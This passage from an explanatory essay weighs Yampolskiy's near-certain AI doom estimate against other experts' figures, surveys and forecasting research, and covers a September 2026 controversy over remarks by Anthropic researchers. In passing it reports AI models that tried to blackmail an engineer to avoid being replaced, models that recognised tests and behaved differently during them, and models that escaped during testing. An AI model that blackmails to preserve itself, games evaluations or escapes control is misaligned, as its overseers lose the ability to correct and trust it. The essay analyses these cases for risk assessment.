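The impossibility results rule out guarantees of control, but the lack of a guarantee does not make failure nearly certain. For example, Yampolskiy quotes a result by Alfonseca and colleagues, who proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm humans. For any computation, one can write a program that harms people only if the computation finishes. A perfect harm-checker could therefore determine whether any given computation ever finishes, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do.

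Yampolskiy notes that this proof rules out only a method that works for every program. Programmers routinely prove that particular programs will finish, even though no method can do so for all of them. Developers could likewise refuse to run any AI they can't check. He would answer that a design simple enough to check would not be superintelligent, which may be true, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

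He also chose to analyse the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and left easier cases for later work. Analysing the worst case is good practice in security, where attackers look for the weakest point, but an overall probability of doom has to account for the easier cases too.

He gets from "no guarantee" to "almost no chance" by adding a separate premise. He writes that the first AGI will in effect be a random draw from the designs that are easiest to build, and that the chance of drawing a safe one is "infinitely small". Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has objected that people build AI and have a say in what it becomes. Yampolskiy replied by comparing AI to an alien plant. But gardeners choose their seeds and pull up what they don't want, and developers train models on human writing and then select for good behaviour. On Triggernometry, Yampolskiy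 argued that this selection favours models that are good at passing tests, including by deceiving the testers. That is a real danger and may well make a good outcome unlikely. But it also means that the draw isn't random, so we can't infer the odds from how rare safe designs are among all possible minds.

Yampolskiy writes that "loss of control to AI doesn't necessarily mean existential risk," and gives the example of babies, who have no control over their parents but are much safer with them. On Triggernometry he described life as a superintelligence's pet as "one of the better outcomes", but noted that owners sometimes neuter their pets or have them put to sleep. Even a small chance of such a life, or of the zoo he described to Fridman, keeps the risk of extinction below 99.999999%.

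Doubt about the argument limits the figure further. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Yampolskiy's argument is wrong, and that the risk in that case is 20%. Even if doom is certain when he is right, the total risk is 99% plus 0.2%, or 99.2%. For the total to reach 99.999999%, the chance that he is wrong could be no more than one in 80 million. He told Fridman that mathematicians have found errors in theorems that people had accepted for hundreds of years, and said, "I could be wrong. I've been wrong before." By his own view of how far proofs can be trusted, 99.999999% is far too high.

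### His replies, his critics and the recent evidence

Yampolskiy's main defence is that he has many arguments, from control theory to computer security, and needs only one to succeed. Several independent arguments do strengthen a conclusion, but most of his share the same gap, because they show that perfect control is impossible without establishing how often imperfect control would fail.

Yampolskiy also told Fridman that drug companies and carmakers have to show that their products are safe, so AI companies should have to explain why a superintelligence "definitely cannot mess up". This is a good reason not to build one yet, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. Regulators keep an untested drug off the market without believing that it would kill 99.9% of patients. Yampolskiy made a stronger argument when he asked Fridman how likely he thought he was to be wrong. Even at 10%, Yampolskiy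 said, betting all of humanity "seems irrational", and this argument works at Musk's estimate as well as at his own.

His paper quotes several people who think the problem may be solvable. Yudkowsky, himself a pessimist, warned that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone could devise, which a single counterexample would refute. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it is impossible. Tobias Baumann, who studies suffering risks, put the chance of aligning advanced AI with its operators' goals, at least in a narrow sense, at about 80% after allowing for others' views. Yampolskiy's complaint that these are opinions without proofs is fair, but only someone claiming certainty would need a proof. In a later interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, AI industry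 veteran Jerry Kaplan also rejected the doomers' case.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports part of Yampolskiy's case. On Triggernometry he discussed an experiment in which some models tried to blackmail an engineer after learning they would soon be replaced. He also said that models had learned to recognise tests and behave differently during them. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of models that escaped during its own testing. These cases make it harder to trust good behaviour in the laboratory. But developers and researchers found and survived these failures, and current models do roughly what people want most of the time.

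Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how well far more powerful AIs would treat people, and about how relevant it is that most of today's AIs seem "pretty nice". Neither view supports a probability of 99.999999%. To move from 99% to that figure, a person would need evidence about a million times more likely if Yampolskiy is right than if he is wrong. Models sometimes deceive their testers, but one would expect that whether control is impossible or merely difficult.

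### Narrow AI instead

Yampolskiy wants companies to keep building narrow AI systems, each for one kind of problem, but never a general superintelligence. His example is the AI that predicts how proteins fold, which won its makers a Nobel Prize even though it can do nothing else. He said on Triggernometry that researchers could tackle cancer in the same way, one disease at a time. He thinks people can make narrow systems safe because such systems can fail in only a limited number of ways, whereas a general system can fail in infinitely many.

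Yampolskiy told Fridman that developers of general AI should pause, not until a set date, but until they can explain, predict, control and verify their systems and communicate with them unambiguously. If he is right that they can't, the pause would become a permanent ban. In 2024 he doubted that the world would listen, and he expected enforcement to fail once anyone could train a dangerous model on a desktop computer. By April 2026 he was a little more hopeful, saying that the United States and China "could and should" reach an agreement.

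The proposal would keep much of the medical benefit that Musk and Bostrom hope for, which weakens the case for risking superintelligence. But it would give up most of the abundance Musk describes, which depends on machines that can do almost any job. Yampolskiy valued that free labour at about $10 trillion a year, which is also why companies prefer general systems.

The boundary of narrow AI is also hard to define. In his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy suggested combining many powerful narrow systems, but acknowledged that together they might act as an AGI. He told Fridman that the models of 2024 were already "well beyond narrow AI", so a rule allowing only narrow tools would affect products that hundreds of millions of people already use.

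## What other people estimate and how far such numbers can be trusted

Musk's 10–20% is close to what several leading AI researchers have said, while Yampolskiy's near-certainty is rare even among people who want to stop AI.

| Person | Estimate | Event | Time horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | under 0.01% | "doom", undefined | none given | listed in 2025 |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | about 3% | "doom", mainly extinction | none given | July 2025 |
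| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic researcher | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | September 2026 |
| Elon Musk | 10–20% | AI ends humanity | none given | March 2024 |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | "doom", undefined | none given | listed in 2025 |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | September 2025 |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | over 80% | "doom", undefined | none given | listed in 2025 |
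| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 95% | "doom", undefined | none given | listed in 2025 |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | AI eliminates humanity | a hundred years | 2024 |

The four figures marked "listed in 2025" come from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which took them from secondary sources, including Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI. The figures are rough. For example, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that LeCun said any guess is a wild one and that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". It is hard to derive the 0.01% figure from that comparison.

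Amodei's 25% has also changed in the retelling. He told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) restates as a 25% chance of human extinction. Hubinger's number is smaller than Amodei's, but he may well be more pessimistic, because he was talking about the death of every human within ten years.

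Marcus had thought extinction "vanishingly unlikely", since people are resourceful and live all over the planet. He raised his estimate because of Musk's remarks at the launch of Grok 4 and the chatbot's antisemitic posts. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus worries that a reckless person with worldwide influence could put a badly controlled AI into robots and weapons. On this view, it matters a great deal who builds the technology, which Yampolskiy denies.

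Some insiders won't give a number. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Royle that the risk is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be "just me guessing" (*Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, 2026). A list of famous estimates leaves such people out, so it is a poor guide to what the whole field believes.

### Surveys and tournaments

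The research group AI Impacts has run the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading venues, out of about 20,000 invited. One version of the question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Across the different wordings, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

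Musk's 10% was therefore an ordinary answer for an AI researcher in 2023, and his 20% was a little above the mean. Yampolskiy's 99.9% was extreme. Given a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, at most 14% of respondents could have answered 99.9% or higher, and the real share was surely much smaller.

The people who answered may have been more worried than those who didn't. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed a doomer's point of view. In an extreme case of self-selection, organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience an adapted version of the question beforehand, and the mean answer was 50.5%.

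The 2023 results are also old. AI Impacts' *FAQ* confirms a further round in 2024, which over 1,000 researchers answered that December.

In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared AI experts with superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections and wars. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other and could earn money for succeeding, but few people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the results for extinction caused by AI by 2100. The experts' median was 3%, and a quarter of them said 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them said 1% or less. Musk's 10% falls in the upper half of the experts' answers and his 20% in the top quarter, but both are far above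 nearly all the superforecasters' answers.

Yampolskiy's figure assumes that someone builds superintelligence, whereas the tournament's estimates include the possibility that nobody does. This difference explains little of the gap. An expert who puts extinction at 3%, and thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, can't put the risk from superintelligence, if it is built, above 6%. To accept Yampolskiy's 99.9% as well as the 3%, the expert would have to think superintelligence only about 3% likely this century.

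More recent estimates are not much higher. In May and June 2026 the Institute asked its standing panel of experts how likely AI is to cause the death of at least a tenth of humanity. They estimated 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. That September, the Institute asked four leading AI models a similar question, and their median answers were 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. This definition of catastrophe is broader than extinction because most people could survive, but it excludes a loss of control in which nobody is killed. The models' median for 2100 is within Musk's range, but it is not independent support for his estimate because their training data presumably includes much of the human debate.

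### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field set out to explain why estimates vary. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements about AI and how well they knew various technical terms, but did not ask for probabilities.

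The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Even so, 77% of all respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. Many must have held both opinions or come close to it. The two are compatible, because someone who puts the risk at 2% can find Yampolskiy's near-certainty absurd and still want colleagues to work on the risk.

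Yampolskiy clearly belongs with those who see AI as an uncontrollable agent. Musk is harder to place because Field's division leaves out his view. He also expects humans to lose control, but he thinks the machines will probably be kind.

Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the arguments. 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like power and self-preservation. People who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation). The causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Field's own experiment also counts against his explanation. He gave each respondent one of four short readings, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a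 neutral news article, and none clearly changed respondents' views.

The sample also had only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme. Field took his classification of objections from Yampolskiy, who is not neutral about them.

### September 2026

Until September 2026, p(doom) was mostly a topic for specialists. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." He thought executives spoke more mildly to the press than in private.

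Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. He also said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Coxon's post passed 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Fortune (2026) called it perhaps the first AI warning to reach the mainstream.

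Many people took Hubinger's post for fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and warning that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. The charge is weak against Coxon, who had left the company and was accusing it of gambling with people's lives. It is a little more plausible against Hubinger, though saying that his employer can't control its future product could also put investors off. Researchers had also been giving such estimates for years before there was anything to sell.

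Others took Hubinger at his word and were angry. The writer Cal Newport titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Axios compared the situation to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside a lab for great uncertainty about something new, but people outside heard a safety official admit to a risk that no regulator would allow.

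Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, also wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of this in the very near term. His forecast is conditional, like Yampolskiy's, but he allows that better alignment research could change the outcome.

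The public was worried well before Coxon resigned. When YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults in October 2025, 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) points out that 85% of the chatbot users in the same poll found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. People attach very different numbers to the same words, so the poll doesn't show that most Americans have a p(doom) above 50%. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, for example, she called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

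Since the controversy, more than half of the AI researchers in a survey have said they want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, as *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November. A researcher can want that without being nearly as certain of catastrophe as Yampolskiy is.

### Too unreliable to guide policy?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore all these numbers. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting past cases or by deriving it from a trusted theory. Scientists can do both for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate to large ones, and they can use physics to estimate how large an impact would be catastrophic. AI forecasters have no past cases to count and no theory from which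 to calculate how likely people are to lose control of AI, so their estimates are guesses.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record, which is often why we trust their guesses, is almost no evidence of how well they predict rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. The other is better, but showing this with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every tiny risk for a lifetime without anyone being able to tell from their record.

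The same difficulty affects Yampolskiy's estimate. If the true risk were 99.9%, an observer would have to watch about 3,000 civilisations build superintelligence to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one survive. No conceivable record could show that 99.999999% was the right figure instead.

Even Hinton, from whom Musk took his 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Sebastian Benthall, in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), complains that forecasters don't say what the hazard is. If the fear is that AI will help someone design a deadly virus, virologists know more about the danger than AI researchers do, and better public health would protect people whoever designed it. This is good advice for that one route to catastrophe, but it helps less against a system that looks for any route people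 have left open.

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends such estimates in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that probabilities are useful even for unique events and can inform policy. Stating them also lets others check who has been right about AI progress, although nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way.

A better defence is that governments have to decide something, and every decision implies an estimate. If officials let companies build superintelligence because a good outcome would be 25% better than going without it, they are treating the risk of extinction as below 20%. If they refuse to state a number, they are still making that judgement, but it is harder for others to criticise. Refusing also doesn't settle whether to restrict AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions would probably increase the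 risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their blog AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

They propose dealing with uncertainty by choosing policies that do some good whether the risk is large or negligible. Many policies, such as preparing for engineered viruses, meet that test. But Musk and Yampolskiy disagree about whether to build superintelligence, and no single decision on that is sensible both at the superforecasters' 0.38% and at 99.9%.

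Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat 10% and 15% as different findings. But a rough number is still more informative than "serious risk". When Hubinger said "over 10%", the public learned that he considered extinction a real possibility within their lifetimes, and they could ask him why.

### What a good record on AI progress is worth

If no one can score extinction forecasts, perhaps the people who have been right about AI so far deserve more trust. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem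 in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had expected faster progress than most, but had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who relies on extinction forecasts should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because trained forecasters usually beat specialists. The specialists' forecasts of AI progress were more accurate, however, which weakens this part of their argument. If superforecasters put the risk at 0.38% partly because they thought superintelligence was a long way off, that figure is probably too low.

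The estimate may not be far too low, however. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving this century and putting the risk at 3.8% if it does. Making its arrival certain would raise the estimate tenfold, to 3.8%, still well below Musk's 10%. Faster progress makes superintelligence more likely to arrive soon, but it doesn't show what superintelligence would do, which is where Yampolskiy differs from almost everyone else. The Forecasting Research Institute's AI models produced a similar result. On the assumption that AI would improve faster than expected over the next six months, their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by about 40%, from a starting point below half a percent.

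Skill at predicting what AI can do hasn't carried over well to predicting its effects on society. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a scenario for 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo was right about chatbots, AI agents and the cost of training, but he expected far more AI propaganda and political persuasion than there has been. Todd similarly found that most forecasters underestimated the technology but correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far. Whether AI kills everyone depends on both the technology and how governments and the public respond to it, and forecasters have predicted those responses much less well.

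Some of this evidence favours the pessimists. Cleo Nardo credits the same forecasters with anticipating, by reasoning alone, that AIs would be hard to align. But that problem has appeared in systems people can still switch off, which doesn't show how often it would be fatal in systems they can't switch off. AI forecasting systems don't remove this uncertainty either. They now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers don't yet know how quickly that success fades on unusual ones.

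The company leaders came closest on the speed of progress, but they see their own models months before anyone else and decide how much to spend on the next ones. They have no such advantage in predicting how a superintelligence would treat people, so their accuracy about speed gives little reason to trust Amodei's 25% or Musk's 10–20%.
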